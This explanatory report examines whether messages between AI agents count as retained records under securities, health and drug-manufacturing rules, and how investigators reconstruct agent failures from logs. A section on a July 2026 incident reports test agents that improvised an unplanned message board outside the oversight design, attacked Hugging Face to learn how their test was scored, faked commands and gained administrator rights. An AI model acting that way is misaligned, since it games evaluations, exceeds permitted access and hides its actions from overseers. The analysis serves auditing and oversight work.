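### When nobody sends or receives the message

In the compliance officer's case, a person sends or receives the message. The analysis below extends the arguments to messages between agents, and it is not settled law.

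In the broker's system, the customer's chat with the client agent is clearly a record because it is between a member of the public and the firm. If an employee tells the portfolio agent to review the customer's account, that instruction has the same status as the compliance officer's prompt. Only the client agent's message to the portfolio agent, "short horizon, low risk", has no person on either side.

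That strengthens the argument from ordinary usage, because people don't usually say that programs communicate with each other the way colleagues do. But the rule refers to communications sent "by the member, broker or dealer", which means the firm. A firm can send a customer an automatic trade confirmation with no employee involved, so the lack of a human author doesn't decide whether a message counts as a communication under the rule.

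A harder problem is that both agents belong to the same broker, so the broker would be sending a message to itself. Only the phrase about inter-office memoranda and communications can cover that. The broker could argue that two programs on one server are not two offices. An examiner could answer that the agents do work that used to belong to two employees, an adviser and a portfolio manager, and that a note between them would have been a record.

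Paragraph (b)(11) of the rule gives the broker some support. It covers notices to customers of a broker's internal trading system and expressly includes those sent by "other automated means". The SEC evidently knew how to mention automated messages, but it did not do so in (b)(4). This support is modest because (b)(4) already begins with "all communications".

The argument about the AI company's staff works badly here because it would make the duty depend on whose computers the agents run on. Their messages reach an outside company if they run on its servers, but stay with the broker if they run on the broker's own machines. That difference has little to do with protecting investors.

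A message's appearance is also a poor test of whether it is a record. "Short horizon, low risk" looks like a note between colleagues when an agent sends it in words, but not when it sends the same finding as a block of numbers. If the logging duty depended on appearance, a broker could escape it by making its agents' messages harder to read.

The argument from purpose is the strongest, because the four words are good evidence of why the broker sold the shares. But that argument alone would cover far too much, because every intermediate calculation might help an investigator, and nobody thinks a broker must archive each one as correspondence.

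A sensible limit would be to count a message as a record only if it replaces a memo or instruction that one employee would otherwise have given another. "Short horizon, low risk" meets that test, but a request to resize a chart does not, and such a request would hardly relate to the broker's "business as such" either. No regulator appears to have adopted this test, so a broker that relied on it would risk keeping too few records or too many.

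The case for keeping a message is much stronger if the customer's own agent sent it to the client agent. The broker has then received something from outside, on behalf of a customer and about her account, so it can no longer say that the message was internal.

### Broker records that need no "communication"

Even if a broker successfully argues that messages between its agents are not communications it must keep, it may still have to record much of their content. Rule 17a-3 requires a memorandum of each brokerage order and of any other instruction to buy or sell securities, even if it is not carried out. The portfolio agent's message to sell 500 shares is arguably such an instruction. If so, the broker would have to record its terms, though not keep the message itself, and Rule 17a-4 would require it to keep the memorandum for three years.

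Surveillance reports are another example. Under Rule 17a-4(e)(8), a broker must keep for eighteen months any report it produces to review customer accounts for unusual activity. The rule would still cover a report that one agent wrote for another to assess. The broker may instead regenerate a report when a regulator asks for it, but a language model can produce a different report from the same data, so storing the original is safer.

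The rule also covers evidence that a customer has given somebody discretion over an account. If the customer allowed the three agents to trade without asking her first, the broker must keep the document that gave them permission. An investigator could then see what authority the agents had, even without their messages.

Investment advisers have a separate rule, 204-2, which requires them to keep records for five years. It covers written communications that an adviser receives or sends on listed subjects, such as recommendations and orders. The rule does not mention inter-office memoranda, so an adviser has a better argument than a broker for not keeping messages between its own agents.

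A broker must either store electronic records so that nobody can alter or erase them, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of changes from which it can recreate the original. Its recordkeeping system must also be able to produce a copy in "a human readable format" as well as in a usable electronic one. The readability requirement applies to the copy, so a broker could print a block of numbers as digits on a page, and an examiner could read the digits without learning what one agent had told the other.

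### What FINRA suggests and what it requires

FINRA has discussed AI agents twice but has not said whether a message between agents is a record. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) reminds firms that its binding rules are technologically neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. It names supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing as areas where this use can raise issues.

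The more specific passages in FINRA's report are suggestions, and FINRA states that the report creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. Firms that monitor generative AI may store logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting" and track which version of a model they used and when. Firms that develop agents may wish to consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions, how to monitor their access to systems, and where to involve a person. FINRA warns that an agent's reasoning over several steps can make an outcome hard to trace.

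*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert on FINRA's website, describes six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. They include agents that talk to customers, agents that look for market manipulation and agents that execute trades. Ruppert, who helps lead FINRA's work on generative AI, writes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. The post carries the same disclaimer as the report and does not discuss what agents send each other.

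A broker that kept no agent logs would therefore not breach either document. It might still breach FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. If the portfolio agent sold shares for hundreds of customers and no supervisor could find out why, the broker would struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable. But it could comply with the rule without keeping a complete archive of messages.

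### The industry's proposal

In October 2025 SIFMA, the main trade association for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, asked the SEC to narrow the rules. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025) proposes to drop "business as such" from (b)(4) and to limit the duty to messages about defined kinds of securities business. The proposal would also protect a firm that had reasonable retention policies but failed to keep some messages.

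The letter asks the SEC to exclude "any inputs into and outputs from" AI tools, on the ground that they are not communications between natural persons. The attached draft rule has no separate exclusion for AI, but it would cover only two kinds of message, both involving people who must be registered with the broker or who work on certain swaps. The first kind is between one of these people and either a customer who is a natural person or another broker. The second is sent to several of these people within the firm. The message "short horizon, low risk" would clearly fall outside that rule.

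SIFMA presents the exclusion as a clarification, "for the avoidance of doubt", but it requires new wording because the current paragraph does not mention natural persons. A broker relying on the current rule can't assume that it already contains this limit.

The draft might also exclude more than SIFMA intends. On a literal reading of the draft, a chat between the client agent and a customer involves nobody who must be registered with the broker. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) could therefore stop covering the chat, although a customer who received bad advice would need that record most. FINRA's rules on communications with the public would still apply, and SIFMA does not propose to reduce firms' duty to supervise.

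In May 2026 the association sent the SEC figures on what the present rules cost. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) draws on what it calls "small informal surveys" of its industry. The main results were:

| Item | What firms reported |
|---|---|
| Communications kept on a typical weekday | 28 million at large firms; from hundreds of thousands to over 1 million at several smaller ones |
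| Annual storage cost, brokers | $80,000 to about $37 million |
| Annual storage cost, investment advisers | About $500,000 to more than $10 million |
| Staff time each year, apart from supervision | 2,000 hours at smaller firms; 42,320 at one large firm |
| Firms that had never permanently deleted messages they did not have to keep | 44% |
| Fewer messages if only those to or from registered people counted | 15% to 45% |
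| Fewer messages if the duty on internal messages were narrower | 10% to 45% |

Over a year of 250 working days, 28 million messages a day comes to about 7 billion, so the letter's annual figure of over 1 trillion is a miscalculation.

These numbers come from an association that wants the rule changed, and the letter does not give the number of firms that answered. They still make it plausible that firms keep a great deal they don't need. The narrower duty on internal messages would exclude many messages between people as well as automated and bot-generated ones, so the survey can't be used to work out how much agents add to the total.

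Agents could add many messages to a firm's records. As a rough estimate, if the broker's three agents handled 100,000 requests a day and exchanged ten messages on each, they would produce a million messages a day, as many as some of the smaller firms now keep in total. Short text messages cost little to store, but searching and reviewing them, and finding the few that mattered to a complaint, would probably cost more.

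### The SEC's plans for October 2026

The SEC's rulemaking agenda of 7 July 2026 listed two relevant proposals for October. One would clarify the phrase "business as such" in Rule 17a-4, and the other would amend the recordkeeping rule for investment advisers. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) reports that the adviser proposal is meant to address the rule's "appropriate scope" and the burdens of electronic communications.

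The SEC does not appear to have proposed either change as of early December 2026. It did act on another item planned for the same month. *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (Shaw, 2026) reported a proposal on the custody of client assets on 2 October. The delay to the record rules means little in itself, since most practitioners do not treat the agenda's dates as meaningful, according to Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026).

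Clarifying "business as such" might not help a broker that uses AI agents. The phrase concerns what a message is about, and a message about selling a customer's shares is about the broker's business on almost any definition. To help, the SEC would have to define "communication" or specify who must send and receive one, and the 1935 wording applies until it does.

### Trading rules that preserve orders

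Article 16(7) of the EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms to record telephone conversations and electronic communications that relate to certain transactions or are intended to lead to them. The duty covers communications made on equipment that firms provide to employees or contractors, or allow them to use. The article was clearly written with people in mind, and applying it to two programs on a server would stretch its meaning.

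The more important rules for automated trading concern orders. Article 17(2) applies to algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The broker's portfolio and order agents would fit that description. A firm that trades this way must keep records "sufficient to enable its competent authority to monitor compliance" with the directive.

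A high-frequency trader has a stricter duty and must store "accurate and time sequenced records of all its placed orders", including cancellations, executions and quotations. Technical standards specify the fields to record and require firms to keep the records for five years. High-frequency trading depends on very fast connections and a high rate of messages to the exchange. A chain of language models will usually be too slow to count, but an agent could direct a faster program that does.

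A separate regulation, MiFIR, requires firms to keep the relevant data on all orders and transactions for five years. The technical standards that took effect in 2018 also require transaction reports to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for execution. In the example, those would be the portfolio agent and the order agent. The client agent would not appear in either field, although its four-word message led to the sale.

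The words might still matter under the general test in Article 17(2). If the portfolio agent sent the order agent a limit on how much it could sell, a supervisor would want that limit to check the firm's risk controls. The firm could record the limit as a setting without keeping the message. "Short horizon, low risk" relates less to orderly trading than to whether the sale suited the customer, which other parts of MiFID II govern.

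The EU's clock rules do not add to the records that firms must keep. Article 22c of MiFIR requires trading venues, their members and others to synchronise the business clocks they use to record the date and time of "any reportable event". That term covers an order but not a note between two agents. The tolerance for members is 100 microseconds in high-frequency trading and generally one millisecond in other automated trading. Accurate clocks let supervisors put orders from many firms in sequence.

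### Health records and "activity"

American health-care rules come closer to covering hand-offs because they refer to activity in general. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the law on health information, applies to health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" containing or using electronic health information about identifiable patients.

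Suppose a hospital's referral agent reads a patient's file and tells a booking agent to arrange a heart scan. Reading the file and passing on the patient's details are both activity in such a system. The hospital should be able to record that the referral agent opened the file at 10:15 and sent data from it to the booking agent. The standard does not distinguish between activity by people and by software.

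The standard does not require the hospital to keep the message. It has no detailed specifications, so the hospital decides what to record based on its own risk analysis. Keeping full messages would create more copies of patients' diagnoses, so it would often be better to record only the agent, the file, the time and the destination.

Unlike the trading rules, the health rule requires a hospital to "examine" activity as well as record it. A hospital could not examine its agents' activity if nobody could interpret the log entries. The person examining the log needs to know who used a patient's data and whether they were entitled to. Each agent therefore needs a separate identity, because if four agents share one login, the log cannot show which of them opened the file. The examiner does not need a readable version of everything the agents exchanged.

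HIPAA does not clearly say how long organisations must keep audit logs. The audit-control standard sets no period, but HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, including written records of actions that the Security Rule says they must document. Some organisations keep their logs for six years to be safe, which is reasonable but goes beyond what the standard expressly requires. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed replacing the standard with more detailed requirements.

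### Medicines and changes to a file

The rules for drug makers protect the files that show how they made and tested each batch. In the United States, Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require. Within Part 11, 21 CFR 11.10(e) requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that record "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". Changes must not obscure what a record contained before.

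Suppose a manufacturer has a testing agent that reads results from a laboratory instrument and a batch agent that completes the batch record. The testing agent sends "potency 98.7%, pass", and the batch agent enters "pass". The audit trail must show the entry and its time, but it does not have to contain the message, because the message came before the entry and changed no record.

Whether the message is a record depends on where else the 98.7% result is stored. FDA rules on drug manufacture require laboratories to keep complete data from each test. If the instrument's file contains the result, the message is only a copy. If the result exists only in the message, the manufacturer has to keep the message as test data. An inter-agent message can therefore become a record because of what it contains, even though the rule on audit trails would not have covered it.

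The word "operator" raises a further doubt, because in the 1990s, when the rule was written, it presumably meant a person at a keyboard. A manufacturer could argue that an agent is not an operator and that its entries need no audit trail, but this would defeat the rule's purpose, because a file that software can change undetected is no more reliable than one that an employee can change undetected. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity describes an audit trail as covering the "who, what, when, and why" of a record. For an agent's entry, the "who" would naturally be the agent's name and version.

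Under 11.10(b), a system must also be able to produce accurate and complete copies of records "in both human readable and electronic form" for inspection. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and use its discretion in enforcing some provisions, including those on audit trails. It would still enforce the underlying rules on what records a manufacturer must keep.

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice has similar provisions in Annex 11, on computerised systems. Under the 2011 version, manufacturers should consider, based on risk, keeping an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions. The trail must be "convertible to a generally intelligible form", which comes closer to requiring that people can understand it than the American phrase about human-readable copies does. This requirement covers the trail of changes, but not what the software exchanged beforehand.

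A proposed Annex 22 would add rules on AI. The European Commission published a draft in July 2025, and the consultation closed on 7 October 2025. The draft shows what regulators were considering but imposes no duties, and any final text may differ.

The draft covers models that stay fixed in use and give the same output for the same input. It says that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff would be responsible for checking that the output was suitable. The two agents that decide whether a batch passes would be critical, so a manufacturer that followed the draft could not build them on language models and would have little reason to ask whether their messages were records.

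For models within its scope, the draft would require manufacturers to record which features of the test data contributed to a decision. If a camera system rejected a tablet, for example, an inspector could check whether it had reacted to a crack or a reflection. This is a requirement to explain a model's output, and a manufacturer could meet it without keeping the messages between components.

### The rules compared

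The table shows how each rule would apply to a message that one AI agent sends another. None of the rules expressly addresses such messages, so the answers about them are interpretations of the rules' wording.

| Rule | What triggers a record | Is an inter-agent message caught? | Must it be readable? | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 17a-4(b)(4), brokers | A communication that the firm sends or receives about its "business as such" | Open within one firm; probably yes if it comes from outside | The system must be able to produce a human-readable copy | Three years |
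| US Rule 17a-3, order memoranda | An order or instruction to buy or sell securities | Arguably its terms, if it tells another agent to trade | As above, if stored electronically | Three years |
| MiFID II, Article 16(7) | A call or electronic communication about certain transactions | Probably not, if no employee or contractor takes part | The firm must be able to replay or copy the record | Five years, or up to seven if the authority asks |
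| MiFID II, Article 17(2), and MiFIR, Article 25 | Orders and transactions, and whatever the authority needs to check compliance | Only if it is itself an order, or is needed for that check | High-frequency records must follow set fields | Five years for order and transaction data |
| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.312(b) | Activity in systems with electronic patient information | The hand-off, in most cases; not its full content | Somebody must be able to examine the activity | None stated for logs; six years for required documentation |
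| FDA, 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Entries and actions that create, change or delete a required record | Only if it changes such a record, or is one | Yes, copies of records must be available in human-readable form | As long as the underlying record; for drug batches, usually at least one year after expiry |
| EU Annex 11 (2011), medicines | Relevant changes and deletions, depending on risk | Only if it makes such a change | The audit trail must be convertible to an intelligible form | For batch documents, one year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer |

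## What investigators can reconstruct from agents' logs

Records of what agents did are useful only if someone can work out from them what happened. This was easy for the refused loan applicant, because the log had five steps and the second contained the word "irregular". Many multi-agent systems take dozens or hundreds of steps to produce a result. Researchers have tested how well AI models can find the mistake in such logs, and a large incident in July 2026 showed what human investigators can do with them.

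### Finding the agent and the step

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, an early benchmark containing the logs of 184 tasks that multi-agent systems had failed. An algorithm had assembled the systems behind 126 of the logs, and people had built the rest. Human annotators marked the responsible agent in each log and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Language models then tried to identify both by reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly halving the section to search. Using the best method for each, they identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

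Naming the agent at fault is much easier than naming the step, since the algorithm-built systems had 3.6 agents on average and a guess would often be right. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9% when given whole logs from the hand-built systems. It concludes that a model used this way often picks the right agent for the wrong reason. A lender that knew only that its income agent was at fault would not know whether to fix how the agent reads payslips or how it treats months of low income.

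Later methods have done much better on the same 184 failures. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (September 2025) identified the responsible agent in 57.6% of them and the faulty step in 29.4%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reached 72.3% and 52.7%. Its method maps which earlier outputs each step used, then follows the error back along those links.

One of their examples shows why the links help. A system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent left it out of its comparison, so the decisive step was 16.

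The scores depend on the model and the setup as well as the method. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods under common conditions in November 2026, and their own method scored highest, at 46.7% for the step. They gave the model the correct answer to each task, which an investigator of a real failure may not have.

Finding the right step is harder in longer logs. On a second benchmark, whose logs average 156 steps and come without the correct answers, Luo and colleagues' best accuracy was 23.6%. It rose only to 36.2% when they accepted any step within five of the right one.

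Natural mistakes also seem harder to find than ones researchers plant. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that found the exact step for 90.9% of planted errors. The same approach, retrained on a different benchmark of natural failures, found the step for 27.1%. A firm that tests its logs by planting an error, such as a made-up application with a wrong salary, could therefore overestimate how easily it would find natural ones.

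These results show that a firm can't yet give a long log to an AI model and rely on it to identify the step that caused a failure. They don't show that the logs lacked the answer, because people annotated all 184 failures and the scores measure how often a model agreed with them. The tasks also had correct answers, so everyone knew that something had gone wrong. A loan refusal has no correct answer to check it against, so a lender that treats parental leave as irregular income may never learn that there is a failure to investigate.

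### What makes a log easier to investigate

A log is much less useful if it leaves out what each agent received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, 2026) found that full traces improved attribution accuracy by up to 76.5% over partial ones, because missing inputs hid many causes. This is a reason for the lender to record the message that reached the scoring agent as well as the score it produced.

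Giving a model more text from the log does not always help it find the decisive step in a failure, though. In one comparison, Luo and colleagues gave a model detailed records of every step, and it found the decisive one in 42.4% of the Who&When failures. Accuracy rose to 46.7% when they gave details only of steps linked to the result by hand-offs recorded in the log or by recurring content, such as a number one agent had copied from another.

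A complaint can serve the same purpose. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's objection to something an agent did and traces it backwards. On logs from telecommunications work containing such objections, the method found 32.5% more of the root causes than the strongest alternative. An applicant who writes that her two low months were parental leave gives the lender a similar starting point, if the lender can connect her letter to the trace.

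Even with a complete log, investigators can disagree about which step to blame. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest point where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. It examined 95 failed runs and classed only 42% of the origins as decisions. Suppose a scanner cuts off part of a bank statement and the income agent guesses the missing figure. The origin is the scan, but the decisive step is the guess, which is the mistake someone would want to correct. Neither finding settles legal responsibility, which may lie with the manager who let the agent guess.

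### A message board that nobody had planned

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

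The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI supplied both. The investigators could request more but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, METR identified the agent that started the board on 8 July, to ask for help with a task it could not solve, and the agent that took over its work the next morning. While active, the second agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The reasoning in the transcripts also showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers.

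Investigators could not have reconstructed any of this from a list of times and senders. But readable messages were not always easy to understand. The first message on the board was a few capitalised words joined by underscores, ending in "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". METR thought that other agents would struggle to understand it without more context, yet agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were encoded fragments of files, which nobody could read until they were reassembled.

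Some things stayed uncertain because the records had gaps:

- Agents also communicated in other places, which the copy of the board did not cover.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- A large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why.
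- OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the underlying software on 6 July, after an earlier security problem, and this erased the messages on a previous board.

In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had also faked an action, so that it appeared to run one command while another ran instead. The examples investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, some agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR considers it unlikely that these agents altered the messages in a way that mattered.

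The record was nearly complete and mostly readable, but it was too long for the investigators to check much of it themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators used AI agents to read them, at a cost of about $400,000 in free credits. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and others tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

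### Channels outside the log

The agents kept their board in a shared store of software packages, which nobody had designed to carry messages. A log that covered only the hand-offs in OpenAI's design would have missed all 70,000 messages and files, because the design contained no hand-offs between these agents. Investigators could read the messages only because the store happened to keep them.

The setting was unusual because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many with tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. But several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of such boards among other companies' agents.

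The lender's income agent could do something similar on a small scale by putting a note in a file name in the applicant's folder. If the scoring agent used the note, the official message between them would no longer explain the score. No evidence suggests that lending agents do this. Still, the lender could easily log every file its agents write and every outside address they contact, as well as the planned hand-offs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act arguably supports such logging, since it covers events relevant to identifying risks, whether or not the provider foresaw the channel the agents used. A provider that knows agents can improvise channels would find it hard to justify leaving that possibility out of its risk assessment.

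### Five dimensions of auditability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five dimensions for judging whether a system's records can support an audit. The table applies them to the lender.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the lender would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The income agent's mark and the figures behind it, as well as the fact that it ran |
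| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Retries, approvals and hand-offs, including any second call to the scoring model |
| Policy checkability | Did the system follow a stated rule? | Every field that the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | A chain from the refusal back through the agents to a supplier or member of staff |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection that would reveal later changes |

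Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits a field on which a rule depends, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many other events it contains. Suppose the lender's policy is that a person reviews every refusal based on irregular income, but its log shows no reviewer between the application and the refusal letter. That could mean that nobody reviewed the case, or that an underwriter did and the system had no field to record it. An explicit "review skipped" entry would resolve the doubt.

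Adding such records need not slow a system much. In the group's test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

Nian and colleagues also argue that no system can be accountable without all five dimensions. This follows largely from how they define a complete verdict. METR's investigators established the main course of events even though their coverage had gaps and some entries were falsified. The dimensions are more useful for identifying what a log lacks than for deciding whether it is worthless.

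The framework treats readability largely as part of action recoverability, rather than as one of its five dimensions. It measures action recoverability partly by the share of required fields that an auditor can recover, so a lender could score well with a log of numbers that no auditor could interpret. To prevent this, the lender would have to include the meaning of a message among the required fields.

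### Records the agent does not write

Firms also make general claims about their agents, such as "every action is logged". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the same framework to these claims. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the firm must specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding.

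In a hypothetical case, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log for one email records that a user confirmed it in the chat window. However, the firm's policy requires formal permission from a separate authorisation server, whose log contains none for this email. The mail gateway recorded that the email went out. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false, although the agent's log alone seemed to support it.

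One proven exception is enough to refute a claim that an agent always or never did something, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the log contains every relevant action. The log can't provide that evidence itself, because even a hash chain would look intact if the agent had never logged one of its actions.

The lender could simply compare its agents' log with the bill from the company that prints and posts its letters. If the log shows 412 refusals in March and the bill covers 415 refusal letters, three refusals are missing from the log, and the lender knows which letters to look for. The investigators at OpenAI ran a similar check. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had written them. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's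 relevant activity.

An independent record is harder to obtain for messages inside one system, because they never reach a printer or a mail gateway. The software that carries the messages, rather than the agents, could write the log entries, as long as the agents cannot alter that software. This would protect the lender against a faulty agent. Because the lender controls both logs, a supervisor would be protected against a dishonest lender only if somebody outside the firm also held a copy. Zhao acknowledges that no comparison of records can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

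Article 12 does not specify which component must write the entries, so a lender could comply with a log that its agents wrote themselves, though it would have more trouble using that log to prove that nothing was missing.

### Logs of people working with AI

The ICML paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the main weakness of ordinary logs is in how they record exchanges between people and AI, and calls such logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work of this kind. Besides entries on authority and oversight, it proposes that logs include "repair episodes", in which someone notices and corrects a misunderstanding, and signs of whether the person and the system understood the task the same way.

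The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a real dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the answer, so an ordinary record of the output was enough to prove what the chatbot had told him. A richer log might have helped the airline find out why nobody corrected the answer, but the case does not show that ordinary logs are inadequate. A customer-service chatbot like this one also would not normally be a high-risk system.

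Suppose an AI system ranks job applicants and a recruiter accepts its first choice every time, within three seconds. A log of only the rankings and final decisions would not show whether the recruiter had studied each file. If the provider's risk assessment relies on the recruiter to catch unfair rankings, a record of when the recruiter opened each file and whether they ever disagreed with the system is relevant to identifying a risk. Article 12 would then probably require the system to be able to record this information.

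The claim holds for some systems but is too broad as a general reading of Article 12. A log can provide traceability that suits a system's purpose without explaining every failure. Where human oversight is one of the safeguards, a log that omits it may well not provide this. The lender's four agents refuse applicants without human involvement, so most of the proposed entries would be empty, and its log would depend far more on records of the hand-offs between agents.

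## Channels between agents that carry no text

The lender's agents have so far exchanged text, so a stored message showed what one agent had sent the next. A latent channel carries a model's internal numbers instead of text. Whatever the law turns out to require, a lender that used such a channel could explain its decisions only to the extent that people could interpret those numbers.

### How text becomes numbers

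A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. In a model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this list typically has 4,096 entries.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often 32 or more. Each layer revises every token's list by drawing on the tokens before it. The list that began as the word "low" comes to reflect that the text is about pay in two particular months. Each list a layer produces is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token based on these scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

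Each layer also computes two further lists for every token, called the key and the value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds what it contributes to them. Keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. After a model has read a bank statement, its cache holds keys and values for every token of the statement, in every layer.

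Liu points out that writing a message out as text and reading it back in takes time and can lose information. One token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of hidden states, because a message can contain many tokens and the receiver may not need most of what a hidden state holds. Still, nobody can tell from the words "treat as irregular" how close the income agent came to the opposite finding.

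### LatentMAS

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes text. Each agent first reads its instructions and the question as ordinary text. The software then feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a chosen token, and repeats this up to 80 times. Hidden states differ statistically from the embeddings the first layer normally receives, so the software adjusts them with a fixed matrix calculated once from the model's own tables. The method needs no training.

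When an agent has finished, the software copies its cache from every layer and places it in front of the next agent's own cache. The next agent can then use it as if it had already read that material. If the lender used this design, the intake, income and scoring agents would produce nothing readable, and the decision agent would be the first to produce text.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, medicine and programming, where it was about four times as fast as the same agents exchanging text. Its accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than a single model's, but most of that gain came from using several agents. Compared with agents that exchange text, the reported gain was 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when specialists reported to a summarising agent. A plain average of the differences listed for the Qwen3 models, the main ones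 tested, gives smaller gains of about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. Agents exchanging text were sometimes more accurate. On school mathematics, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 89.8% in sequence with text and 88.2% without.

The group also calculates that one hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter model can carry as much information as 377 tokens of text. The calculation assumes that thousands of features can each be present, absent or reversed independently. The modest gains in accuracy suggest that little of this capacity mattered on these problems.

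### Passing a cache between different models

In LatentMAS, all the agents must run on the same model, or at least on models with layers of the same shape. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) connects different models. Both models read the same question. A small network trained for each pair of models converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and adds the result to the receiver's own cache. The network also learns which of the receiver's layers to leave unchanged.

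With three different senders, passing the cache gave accuracy 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than passing text, and the exchange was 2.5 times as fast on average. In one comparison, the text route took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for the sender to write an 80-token message. The cache route took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to convert the cache. These models were small. The receiver had 0.6 billion parameters and correctly answered at most 55% of the questions in any set. Fu and colleagues found smaller gains with larger receivers, which had less to learn from the sender.

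### No general win over text

Liu's review covers eighteen works published by mid-July 2026 and classifies them by three questions:

- What does the sender pass on? It can be embeddings, hidden states or a cache, and half of the works use caches.
- Which parts of the two models correspond? Two copies of one model need no translation, while different models usually need a trained converter.
- How does the receiver take the numbers in? It can place them in front of its own, add them to its own or replace part of its own.

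By this scheme, LatentMAS passes a cache between matching layers and places it in front, while Cache-to-Cache passes a converted cache and adds it.

The review concludes that the evidence does not show that latent channels generally beat text. The published gains come from different models, hardware and baselines, so nobody can use them to rank the methods, and successes are more likely to be published than failures. In Liu's view, latent channels make most sense where speed matters and the agents are compatible, closely coupled and exchange nothing a user needs to see. Text remains better where people must check the work or where agents belong to different organisations.

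Liu treats the ability to audit a channel as part of its design, not a display that developers can add later. When agents from different firms exchange numbers, the receiver should treat the numbers as untrusted data, check their source and be able to fall back on text. Where auditing is strict, the review recommends a hybrid channel that carries a short readable statement alongside the numbers.

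### Whether the numbers carry anything about the case

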